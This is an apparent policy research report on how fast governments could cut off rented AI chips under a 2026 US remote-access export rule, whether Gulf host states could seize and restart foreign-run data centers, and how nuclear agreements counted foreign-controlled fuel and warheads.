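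Officials may also decide faster once a breakout is under way, because they will already have considered each customer. But the main penalty BIS has announced for existing operators is losing access to future chips. A Malaysian operator halfway through a banned run might accept that, particularly if the customer paid it enough. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS has also mentioned import restrictions, and trade blacklisting through its Entity List, against countries that tolerate evasion. Those measures would hurt, but they wouldn't stop machines already running.

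One notable gap in the rule is that a data center needs no licence if it serves the Chinese company only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks videos for TikTok users, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could legally have a large cluster on those terms and then switch it to a banned run. The switch would break the rule, but somebody would have to notice it before the rule could be enforced.

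The other gap concerns chips in the United States. The rule applies only to an export, a re-export or a transfer abroad, so it seems not to cover Chinese entities that rent chips located in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to cover at least some of this use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. The gap may matter less in practice, because Washington can easily reach operators in the United States.

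### The dispute over legal authority

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute, and then issued the rule without one. It avoids regulating computing time directly by treating a change in a chip's use as a transfer of the chip. This is plausible when a data center hands machines over to a new customer, but less plausible when the operator keeps the machines in place and opens an account for a Chinese firm.

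Another weakness of the 90-day deadline is that, as WilmerHale points out, the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", including the claim that operators may already have broken an older rule if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a site's compute.

Congress has exempted export control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a company that challenged the rule would probably have to argue that BIS had gone beyond the statute. Most large operators are unlikely to risk a challenge because they need Nvidia's next chips. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia has already decided to stop selling to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, which shows that the threat of prosecution can change companies' behavior before any court rules.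 A smaller foreign operator with a single huge customer has less to lose and could keep the chips running while its lawyers contested the rule.

BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. Agencies that needed months to agree on a general policy might not agree quickly on whether to cut off a particular customer.

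### Renters from everywhere else

According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the rule covers companies from 22 countries. A renter based in the Netherlands, India or the Gulf could lease 240,000 H100-equivalents for its own use without triggering the remote-access licence. Washington would then have no record of that customer under the rule and no licence to withdraw.

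The United States has built closer ties with some of these countries. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE from two restricted country groups to a favored one, making it eligible for more licence exemptions. The November rule restored older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE seems to avoid those requirements too, since D:4 is one of the groups it left.

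The US government would normally use sanctions to cut off a state outside the 22 countries. The president declares a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and signs an order, and the Treasury Department lists the people or companies it applies to. American companies then have to stop dealing with them at once, unless the Treasury allows time to wind down. This can be fast once the political decision has been made. President Trump signed an order against the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 6 February 2025, and the Treasury listed the court's prosecutor a week later.

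Sanctions bind a foreign operator less directly. If Indosat were renting chips to a Gulf customer, Washington could threaten to bar Indosat from business with American companies, but it could not order Indosat's staff to close the account. It would have to persuade the company or the Indonesian government. A supplier government could also ask an American operator to suspend a customer voluntarily, since cloud contracts normally allow this when the customer breaks the law or the operator's rules.

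### Cloud cut-offs since 2022

Within about two weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers, largely by their own decision. But many existing customers kept their service, and Microsoft said it would honor its contracts as it scaled down in Russia.

Governments forced a wider cut-off much later. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of business management and industrial design software to Russian companies. Microsoft's Russian distributor, Softline, then told customers that they would lose more than 50 cloud products by the end of March 2024, which was 25 months after the invasion. The US government announced a ban on cloud services for such software in June 2024 and gave companies three months to comply. Service did not generally resume during the next year.

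The same war also shows how fast governments can cut off a service when they consider it urgent. Two days after the invasion, Western leaders agreed to remove several Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments. The EU adopted the law on 2 March and the banks lost access on 12 March, 16 days after the invasion. Detecting the invasion took no time, but the governments still gave SWIFT ten days to carry out the order.

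The ICC case is harder to interpret. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account after the sanctions and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. If the sanctions caused the loss, it took three months at most. Microsoft said that it never stopped or suspended service to the court as a whole, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. Microsoft did not make clear whether it or the court had disconnected him. The case is relevant to revocation because Washington's order targeted one man, and the operator had to work out how far it went. There was no public report that Khan got the account back, and the court later planned to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package.

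The cut-off of Nayara Energy was the fastest of these cases and the only one clearly reversed. The EU sanctioned Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services four days later. Neither India, which did not recognize the sanctions, nor the United States, where Microsoft is based, had asked for the cut-off. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored service by 30 July. A breakout state could also go to court, and a week of extra computing would give the renter 15 percent of its run.

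In the Israeli case, Microsoft acted on its own. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's European data centers, using a system it had begun building several years earlier. Microsoft announced an outside review in mid-August. On 25 September, 50 days after the story was published, it said it had disabled some of the storage and AI services that a unit of the defense ministry was using. An earlier review, in May, had found no evidence that the military was using Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza.

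The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, weeks before Microsoft acted. A state with a half-trained model could react just as fast. Microsoft kept providing other services to the Israeli military, and there was no public sign that it later restored those it had disabled.

These cases are weak evidence about a breakout. Microsoft was involved in all the cloud cases, and none of them concerned a large AI cluster. The stakes were also far lower than they would be if a state were building a system banned by treaty. But these cases are almost the only record there is, and they suggest that an operator needs days to disconnect a customer after deciding to, and that the decision can take anywhere from two days to two years.

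### Estimating the lag

The cases and rules above allow some rough estimates for each step, in days:

| Step | Fast | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the run | 2 | 14 | 90 |
| Decide to stop it | 2 | 14 | 60 |
| Give a legal order | 1 | 3 | 90 |
| Close the account | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 6 | 35 | 247 |

The fast column assumes that the operator monitors large runs and reports them, and that the government decides as quickly as Western leaders did on SWIFT. The slow figure for noticing matches the Malaysian case, where officials were still checking press reports three months after the Chinese engineers arrived with hard drives. The slow figure for deciding is a little longer than Microsoft took in the Unit 8200 case. The ninety days for an order are based on the grace periods in the November rule and in the 2024 sanctions on software for Russia. The closing times assume an American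 operator, and a foreign operator that refused to cooperate could take much longer.

On the fast timetable, the renter would lose access 13 percent of the way through its 47-day run. On the middle one, it would lose access about three-quarters of the way through, and on the slow one, 200 days after the run had finished. Even on the fast timetable, the renter could finish a run of up to about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so a cut-off protects best against very large runs.

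A supplier government could shorten the lag by drafting the order in advance, agreeing with operators on whom to call, and requiring immediate reports of any run above a set size. These steps would help most with noticing and deciding, which take up 28 of the 35 days in the middle column.

Some of the measures under way would make smuggling harder to hide but would help less against a breakout that used rented chips, because those chips would be where their owner said they were. Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets the US government check where chips are. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have also agreed to put in the defense bill, would require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad. Malaysia plans to make data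 centers disclose their chip imports and power use.

### Reasons to hesitate

Money is the most obvious reason for delay, though probably not the strongest. Tencent's Japanese lease is worth $1.2 billion to the provider, and Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in three months from sales of less advanced chips to the Chinese region. Companies with this much at stake lobby hard. Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to oppose his earlier bill to give American buyers priority for AI chips. They may also have allies in the White House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly that month to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned in a scandal.

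However, the same scandal increased support in both parties for tighter controls, and the November rule came out a few days after Huang resigned. A government would be unlikely to keep a lease going for a few billion dollars if it knew the customer was building a system it considered catastrophic. Revenue matters more earlier, when officials decide how closely to monitor customers and how much evidence to demand.

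Allied reactions could hurt the US more than losing any one lease. People cited both Nayara's week without email and Khan's lost account as reasons to buy less from American cloud companies. If Washington shut down a friendly government's clusters and turned out to be wrong, many other governments would move their work elsewhere, and the US would have less leverage in the next crisis. Officials might reasonably want to warn the ally first, which would give it time to copy the model weights to other machines.

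The evidence would rarely be conclusive. The White House science director could say only that Moonshot had "likely" trained its models on the chips in Thailand. For a breakout in progress, officials might have a power reading, a customer's name and an intelligence report that they couldn't show anyone. BIS has been cautious about interrupting work even when the legal position was clearer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that at the end of May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that chips for companies from the listed countries need a licence wherever the chips are sent, but told genuine data center operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing such chips "until further notice".

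Finally, the supplier might want the renter to succeed. Washington could decide that an ally's system would strengthen its own side, or that it could share the results while denying responsibility. The revocation lag would then have no upper limit. Beijing would find it difficult to tell this apart from slowness, since a supplier that was deliberately letting the work continue would also say it was still investigating. Beijing can therefore give less weight to a possible cut-off when Washington treats the partner more favorably.

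A supplier government could make its intentions easier to check by giving a treaty's inspectors the customer records it collects for itself, or by agreeing in advance that operators must suspend any run the inspectors challenge until somebody explains it. Under the November rule, operators and suppliers report only to BIS.

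## Whether a host state could keep using a foreign-run data center after the supplier withdraws

If the supplier withdraws, a host state can send police to the data center and keep the machines, whereas a customer renting chips located in Texas loses access when the operator closes its account. The territorial count assumes the host state could then train a model on the machines, and the strict count assumes it couldn't. The Gulf is a good place to test both assumptions because American companies are joining very large projects there.

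### Who owns and runs the Gulf campuses

According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, G42 leads the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Stargate UAE, the first phase, will cost $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026.

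When G42 and its American partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, they said G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. This division of work is still unsettled. OpenAI planned to take a fifth of the campus but had signed no lease by September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

In Saudi Arabia the main company is HUMAIN, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In October 2026 it added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

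The US government approved the first large chip sales to G42 and HUMAIN in November 2025. G42 could buy about 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025). That is about a third of its yearly share under the 2025 pact. HUMAIN got permission to buy 35,000 Blackwells and expects to need 400,000 over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s, 35,000 Blackwells would take 134 days to perform 10²⁷ operations, and 400,000 would take 12 days.

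In July 2026 BIS dropped the licence requirement for a list of buyers in the UAE. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), does not limit how many chips they can receive. Sales to Saudi Arabia still need licences.

| Buyer | Who controls it | Chips approved | Main published condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | UAE government | No stated limit | Every end user must be on the approved list |
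| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | UAE national security adviser | 35,000 in 2025, then no stated limit | As above, and approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it or they become US companies |
| Eight US companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | US owners | No stated limit | Every end user must be on the approved list |
| HUMAIN | Saudi sovereign wealth fund | 35,000 in 2025 | Security and reporting requirements, not spelled out |

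The November 2026 rule kept the exception for approved buyers in the UAE, as Holland & Knight note.

The first row matters most for a breakout estimate because the Emirati armed forces can now buy advanced chips and run them in their own buildings, with no American operator to lock them out. Such chips would be very close to owned compute. The July rule does not extend this approval to state-owned companies or government contractors.

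The rule doesn't specify how a site must operate. G42 says it will run its chips under a "Regulated Technology Environment", a compliance system that follows Commerce Department guidelines, but the announcement in Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) doesn't list the system's terms. Outsiders don't know how many chips are running in Abu Dhabi, who holds the administrator accounts, or whether G42's staff can enter the machine halls alone.

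Nobody outside the two governments seems to know what the condition that G42 and others "become US companies" means. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control lawyers and other specialists said they had never seen such a condition. It might require only registering G42 in an American state, or it might require selling a majority stake. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 would become mostly American-owned, according to the Wall Street Journal article *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, republished by Hindustan Times. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status instead.

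If G42 became American, Washington would gain authority over it under the nationality principle, and a strict count would exclude its chips from the UAE's total. But the same people might still run the same machines in Abu Dhabi, so the change of nationality alone should barely alter the estimate. If the approval expired instead, G42 would keep the chips it had but need a licence to buy more.

### Getting the machines to run again

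Suppose a Gulf government announces that it is taking over an American-run data center, and the operator responds by locking everyone out and telling its staff to leave.

The operator can cancel every account within minutes and can make the stored data unreadable by withholding encryption keys kept abroad. But the host wants the processors, not the data, and its engineers could probably wipe standard servers and install their own software. Ukraine faced a loosely similar problem in the 1990s, when it held Soviet warheads whose codes were in Moscow.

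Whether a host could keep using a data center depends heavily on the type of hardware. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design many of their own servers, with security chips that check the software at startup, and a host might never get some of these servers to run other software. The systems that Nvidia sells to companies such as G42 are meant for buyers to install and run themselves. A seized hall of these Nvidia systems would therefore be more useful to the host than a hyperscaler's hall of the same size.

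Most of the software for training a large model is free, including PyTorch, used to write and train models, and Slurm, which assigns jobs to machines. A prepared host would already have copies. The software that keeps a big cluster running is harder to replace. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta's engineers had to intervene heavily only three times, because their system found most faults and restarted the job automatically. A host without such a system could lose hours at every stop.

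The host state would also need people with experience of large clusters. The UAE is better placed than most countries, because G42 had three of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers in November 2025, according to Khaleej Times. However, most workers in the UAE are foreigners, and some of G42's own engineers might leave as well.

Cooling could fail faster than anything else. A rack of Nvidia's newest chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, and the chips shut down almost immediately if liquid stops circulating through the rack. If the operator's control system runs the pumps and valves, a lockout could stop them too. Local engineers could probably run them by hand or install new controls, since the Gulf has plenty of experience cooling large buildings. The host already controls the electricity supply.

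| What the host needs | When it would feel the loss | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the machines | Minutes | Reinstall them, which may fail on custom servers |
| Cooling and power controls | Minutes to hours | Run them by hand, then replace the controls |
| Management software | Days | Use free software and write the rest |
| Foreign specialists | Days to weeks | Rely on local staff or hire elsewhere |
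| Spare parts | Months | Use stockpiles and strip broken machines |
| New chips | Years | Very little |

No state has seized a large AI cluster, so any estimate of how long a restart would take is a guess. With Nvidia's help, xAI began training on Colossus 19 days after the first rack arrived. A host working without the supplier would probably take longer, perhaps one or two months if it had prepared and half a year if it had not.

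For the hypothetical Gulf host with 250,000 H100-equivalents on its territory, a restart that took one month would raise the breakout time from 47 days to 77, and one that took six months would raise it to about 227. Both figures are far below the 1,170 days the host would need with only the chips it owns. A strict count of owned chips therefore greatly overstates the breakout time unless the operator can disable the machines for good.

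### Spare parts and wear

After a withdrawal, Nvidia would not replace chips that fail. During the Llama 3 training run, Meta traced 148 interruptions to faulty processors and another 72 to their memory. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost chips at a rate of about 9 percent a year. Many of the faults probably needed only a restart, so this figure is pessimistic for a well-run site.

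At that rate, the Gulf host would lose a little over 1 percent of its chips during a 47-day run and have about 75 percent left after three years. If poor maintenance tripled the rate, it would have 73 percent left after one year and 39 percent after three. The host could also take working parts from broken servers. But Nvidia's newest systems join 72 chips in a single rack, so a failure in a shared part can idle many chips at once.

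### Remote disabling and location checks

If the supplier could switch off the chips themselves, reinstalling the software would be useless. Manufacturers of other equipment have done this. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken about $5 million of farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, but found that somebody had locked it remotely.

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch and shouldn't have one. The on-chip mechanisms that Scher and colleagues describe are years from being able to resist a capable state. The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would help the US government locate chips but not shut them down, and a host that had taken over the servers could presumably block the reports. A sudden stop in reports would be a useful warning, but everyone would already know about an open seizure.

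An operator today can still damage a data center as it withdraws. It controls the low-level software on its servers and might be able to leave them in a state that would take the host months to repair. Departing staff could also break equipment. It is not publicly known whether American companies have plans to do this in the Gulf. The host could counter by removing the staff and cutting the outside network links before announcing its plans.

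A supplier that wanted a dependable off switch would have to build it into the chips before delivery. Chips already installed in the Gulf without one will lack it for the rest of their working lives.

### The aircraft that Russia kept

The closest commercial precedent is the fleet of foreign-owned airliners that Russia kept in 2022. Russian airlines leased many of their planes from foreign companies, mostly in Ireland. After the invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the supply of aircraft and parts to Russia and gave lessors until 28 March 2022 to end existing leases. The lessors cancelled the leases and asked for the planes back. A Russian government order banning airlines from returning them took effect on 10 March, two weeks after the invasion.

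Press estimates at the time put the whole fleet at more than 400 aircraft, worth around $10 billion. The best-documented part is the subject of a London lawsuit, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, in which Mr Justice Butcher (2025) decided six claims covering 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion. AerCap, an Irish company, had leased out 116 of the planes. The aircraft had gone to 18 Russian airlines. In June 2025, 39 months after the order, most were still in Russia and carrying passengers, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025).

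The planes stayed in Russia, and the lessors' insurers disagreed about whether ordinary or war-risk cover applied. Butcher ruled that the lessors had lost their planes on 10 March 2022, because the order deprived them of possession and amounted to a government "restraint" or "detention". The war-risk insurers therefore had to pay the agreed values, as Vedder's *Success for Aircraft Lessors in Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* explains. In September 2025 he refused them permission to appeal and ordered them to pay about $240 million in interest, according to Oddy's *Russian aircraft policy claims*.

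Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and support to Russian airlines in March 2022. The airlines kept most of their Boeing and Airbus planes in service for more than three years by buying parts through other countries and taking them from grounded aircraft. This suggests that withholding parts stops complicated machines only slowly.

A data center should be easier to keep running than an airline in several ways. A training run lasts weeks or months, so most spare parts shortages would not have time to develop. A faulty chip delays the work, whereas a faulty engine can kill everyone on board. Russian airlines also had to avoid flying the disputed planes to countries where a court might seize them, and a data center avoids that risk because it stays in one place.

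Russian airlines already had the pilots, mechanics and manuals to fly the foreign-owned planes they kept. That resembles G42 running Nvidia chips with its own staff. An American-run data center in Abu Dhabi is more like a foreign airline's plane with a foreign crew. The lessors also couldn't disable their planes remotely, whereas a cloud company can lock its servers from abroad. The precedent is therefore good evidence about chips that a local company runs, but weak evidence about foreign-run data centers.

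Russia's situation also differed because it has its own aircraft industry. Western governments had already cut off its supplies before it decided to keep the planes, so it lost little more by keeping them. A Gulf government that seized a data hall without warning would cause the cut-off by doing so.

### Attacks on Gulf data centers

The host might also be left with a data center too damaged to use. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the Gulf, in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks on Iran. Drones hit two sites in the UAE directly, and a drone struck close to a third site, in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes damaged the structures, cut power and in some cases led to water damage from firefighting. In April a second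 group of data centers in Bahrain failed, and AWS's whole region there went offline.

On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore data and resources held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. It was still repairing the other two UAE zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that most customers had moved elsewhere before the Bahrain region failed.

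In April Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai denied that any data center there had been damaged, and Iran had offered no evidence, according to *After Amazon facility hit in Bahrain, Iran alleges attack on Oracle* (2026). That month Iran's armed forces also published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. Two people confirmed the site's location to Reuters. It is near an air base that hosts American troops, but there is no report of a strike on the campus.

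The damaged AWS sites sold ordinary cloud services, and AWS has not said how many chips it lost, but they show how long a site can stay out of use. An outage of 198 days is longer than the 134 days that 35,000 Blackwells would need for the usual run. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, without touching the chips. Chips in a wrecked building might survive, but the host would need another site with enough power and cooling to use them.

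A rival that learned of a seizure could therefore respond with force, as could the supplier. Using force would be a much bigger decision than closing an account, because Washington would be bombing a partner that fought beside it against Iran, possibly near its own soldiers.

Emirati officials now expect to spread the campus across several places in the country to help it survive attacks, according to Reuters. They are also considering air defenses, underground halls and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says that work is progressing as planned. The same protection would help the host keep seized chips, although scattered sites are harder to combine for one training run. Brookings doubts that such measures would reliably stop sustained drone swarms or protect the power supply.

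### What seizure would cost the host

The Gulf states have strong reasons not to seize American-run data centers. Nvidia would stop sending chips, and AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals, so within a few years the seized machines would be far behind everyone else's. Washington could also act against Emirati investments in the United States. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Core42 is expanding in New York and Minneapolis. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and it depends on American help against Iranian missiles. In ordinary times these risks make seizure extremely unlikely.

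A state that secretly trained a banned system would expect to lose its suppliers as soon as anyone found out, so seizing the chips would add little to the punishment. It might also think the finished system was worth more than any number of future chips. With 250,000 H100-equivalents, the Gulf host could repeat its 47-day run seven times in a year and still have about nine-tenths of its chips. Losing new supplies would hurt it in the second or third year, when rivals had newer chips.

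Whether the threat of losing future chips deters a host therefore depends on what the host believes about the technology. If it thinks one or two training runs would give it a decisive advantage, the threat won't stop it from seizing the data center. If it expects to need years of experiments and ever larger models, seizure would be self-defeating. A government might badly misjudge which of these is true. Beijing and Tehran couldn't know what the Emirati leadership believed, and both would have reason to fear that it expected a quick, decisive advantage.

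A host's preparations for taking over foreign-run data centers would be easier to observe than its beliefs. It would want local engineers trained on the operator's systems, large stocks of spare parts, cooling controls independent of the operator, and standard Nvidia servers instead of a hyperscaler's custom ones. Each of these has an innocent explanation, especially in a country whose data centers have just been bombed. A host with all four could probably restart within a month or two, while one with none of them might never get the custom servers to work.

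## How nuclear agreements counted foreign-controlled weapons and fuel

A prepared Gulf host might restart a seized data center within a month or two, so an analyst has to decide how to count chips that a state holds but cannot use immediately. Nuclear negotiators faced the same decision about reactor fuel in Iran, Soviet warheads in Ukraine and American bombs in Western Europe. Each time, they left the material out of the total for the country where it was located. Some of their reasons would also apply to chips.

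### Russian-made fuel in Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The deal's technical annex, *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), limited Iran for 15 years to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent, or the same amount of uranium in another chemical form. Uranium hexafluoride is the gas that centrifuges spin to produce the highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb. The Obama administration calculated that this and the other limits would keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one weapon. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

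A purely territorial count would have made the 300 kg limit unworkable. Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr, which Russia built, runs on Russian fuel. Its first load was about 80 tonnes of low-enriched fuel, more than 300 times the limit. With further enrichment, that would be enough for dozens of bombs. The negotiators therefore sorted uranium by its form and by who had made it:

| Material in Iran | Counted toward the 300 kg? |
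|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride, and most other forms | Yes |
| Russian-made fuel assemblies for Russian-supplied reactors | No |
| Other foreign-made fuel for Iran's reactors | No, if the supplier and Iran's authorities certify that it meets international standards |
| Fuel made in Iran | Yes, unless a technical working group agrees that Iran can't readily convert it back to hexafluoride |

Russia had no way to switch off the fuel at Bushehr. Excluding it was safe mainly because it was in the wrong form for a bomb. Reactor fuel consists of ceramic pellets inside metal tubes, while centrifuges need a gas. Iran would have had to cut the tubes open, dissolve the pellets in acid, purify the uranium and convert it to hexafluoride before enriching it. Fuel assemblies are also several meters long and inspectors can count them one by one, so they would probably have noticed if any had gone missing.

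Used fuel contains plutonium, which can also make a bomb. The fuel is so radioactive that workers have to separate the plutonium by remote control inside heavily shielded rooms called hot cells. Iran promised not to separate plutonium for 15 years and not to build hot cells larger than six cubic meters without approval.

Russia and Iran had also agreed in 2005 that the used fuel from Bushehr would go back to Russia. The 2015 annex does not name Bushehr and says only that Iran "intends to" ship out used fuel from its reactors. It is firmer about Iran's redesigned research reactor at Arak, whose used fuel had to leave within a year of unloading, or as soon as it was safe to move. Used fuel from a power reactor normally has to cool for years before it can be shipped, so several years' worth could be in Iran at any time. The ban on separating plutonium therefore mattered at least as much as the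 promise to return the fuel.

The deal set stricter rules for Tehran Research Reactor fuel because it was enriched to almost 20 percent, much closer to weapons grade. The supplying countries would deliver the uranium in lots of about 5 kg, each only after inspectors had confirmed that Iran had turned the previous lot into fuel or targets for the reactor. EEAS (2015), a paper from the deal's Joint Commission, also required the fuel to stay radioactive enough to give off at least 1 rem an hour at a distance of one meter. At that rate, a person standing there would reach the annual American limit for nuclear workers in five hours. Russia also held some of this fuel and returned it in batches, according to a Russian statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Press Release on the Progress of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018).

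The Joint Commission later made smaller exceptions. Iran Watch's *Decision of the Joint Commission* records one for uranium inside a plant that made uranium powder. Iran didn't have to count this uranium while processing it, for up to 120 days, but had to dilute the output to the level of natural uranium.

Other exceptions were not public at first. The Institute for Science and International Security's *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (2016) reported that the commission had not counted low-enriched uranium in several kinds of waste toward Iran's limit. A senior official told the institute that Iran would otherwise have exceeded the limit on the day the deal took effect. The uranium in the waste may have been hard to recover, but outside analysts who relied on the published text would have got the wrong total. The institute argued that governments should announce any exemption when they grant it.

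### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) uses Ukrainian and American archives to describe what Ukraine's leaders thought they had inherited. The arsenal included 176 long-range missiles carrying 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with 1,068 nuclear cruise missiles, and 2,883 shorter-range tactical weapons.

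The authority to launch them stayed in Moscow with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics. The leaders of the four republics with nuclear weapons were supposed to decide on any launch together, over a special telephone line. Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip this step in an emergency.

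SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, distinguished between negative control of these weapons, the power to stop a launch, and positive control, the power to order one. Ukraine had neither over the missiles. In April 1992 its parliament ordered work on technical means to prevent a launch from its soil. The head of Khartron, the Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems, had told the president that month that engineers couldn't add a "blocking button" without Russia's consent. A Gulf state has more control over an American-run data center on its soil than Ukraine had over the missiles, because it can at least cut the power.

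How long would Ukraine have needed to gain positive control? Published answers range from six months to never:

- Russian officers put it at six months to a year, TIME reported during the dispute. They thought Ukraine was trying to break the codes, especially those on its air-launched weapons.
- Western analysts estimated 12 to 18 months for full control of the arsenal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023).
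- War on the Rocks gives no date, but argues that Ukraine had the scientists and factories to take direct control of parts of the arsenal. A plant in Dnipropetrovsk had built 46 of the missiles and could have kept maintaining them.
- King's College London's *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained* concludes that Ukraine could not have launched the missiles or used the warheads. Moscow held the codes, and Ukraine lacked the technical expertise.

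The estimates differ partly over what counts as control. Breaking the lock on a cruise missile is a smaller job than taking over a whole missile force, which may explain why the first estimate is shorter than the second. Russian officers also had a reason to alarm Washington, and a Ukrainian outlet writing after the 2022 invasion had a reason to show that the country gave up something valuable. Nobody tested any of these estimates. They describe a country that had physical possession of the weapons and many of the right engineers, so the King's view looks too confident about a period of several years, though not about the first few months.

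Maintenance would have limited what Ukraine gained from the warheads. In November 1993 the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, claimed that they were safe to store for only another 24 months, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ukraine Warheads Risk Catastrophe, Russian Says*. Kozyrev had an interest in giving this warning, but independent specialists agreed that Ukraine couldn't maintain the warheads. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, also worried about depending on Russia to service them.

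Governments didn't use any of these estimates to settle Ukraine's status. In December 1992 Ukraine's foreign ministry said that the country had an "undeniable" right, as a successor to the Soviet Union, to become a nuclear state. Kravchuk's government claimed ownership of the weapons mainly to get security guarantees and payment for the uranium and plutonium in the warheads. But a ministry report from February 1993, held by the National Security Archive, described an international understanding that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons of its own, only weapons temporarily on its territory under the operational control of a joint command.

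Ukraine agreed in January 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances and reactor fuel, and that December it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons. According to the Belfer Center, Russia had received every warhead from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan by 1996. Ukraine legally counted as having no nuclear weapons throughout, but its estimated breakout time may have been as short as six months. Other governments accepted that legal count but still worked for years to remove the warheads, which suggests that they didn't rely on it to measure the danger.

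### American bombs in Europe

The United States keeps about 100 B61 nuclear bombs at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) assigns all of the world's estimated 12,512 warheads to nine countries, which include none of these five hosts.

The bombs don't count as the host countries' own because American personnel guard and maintain them, and only the US president can release them. Majnemer (2025) adds that the bombs have permissive action links, built-in locks that prevent unauthorized use. The most modern versions need a 6- or 12-digit code and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If the president ordered their release in a war, American crews would hand the bombs to allied air forces, whose pilots train to drop them.

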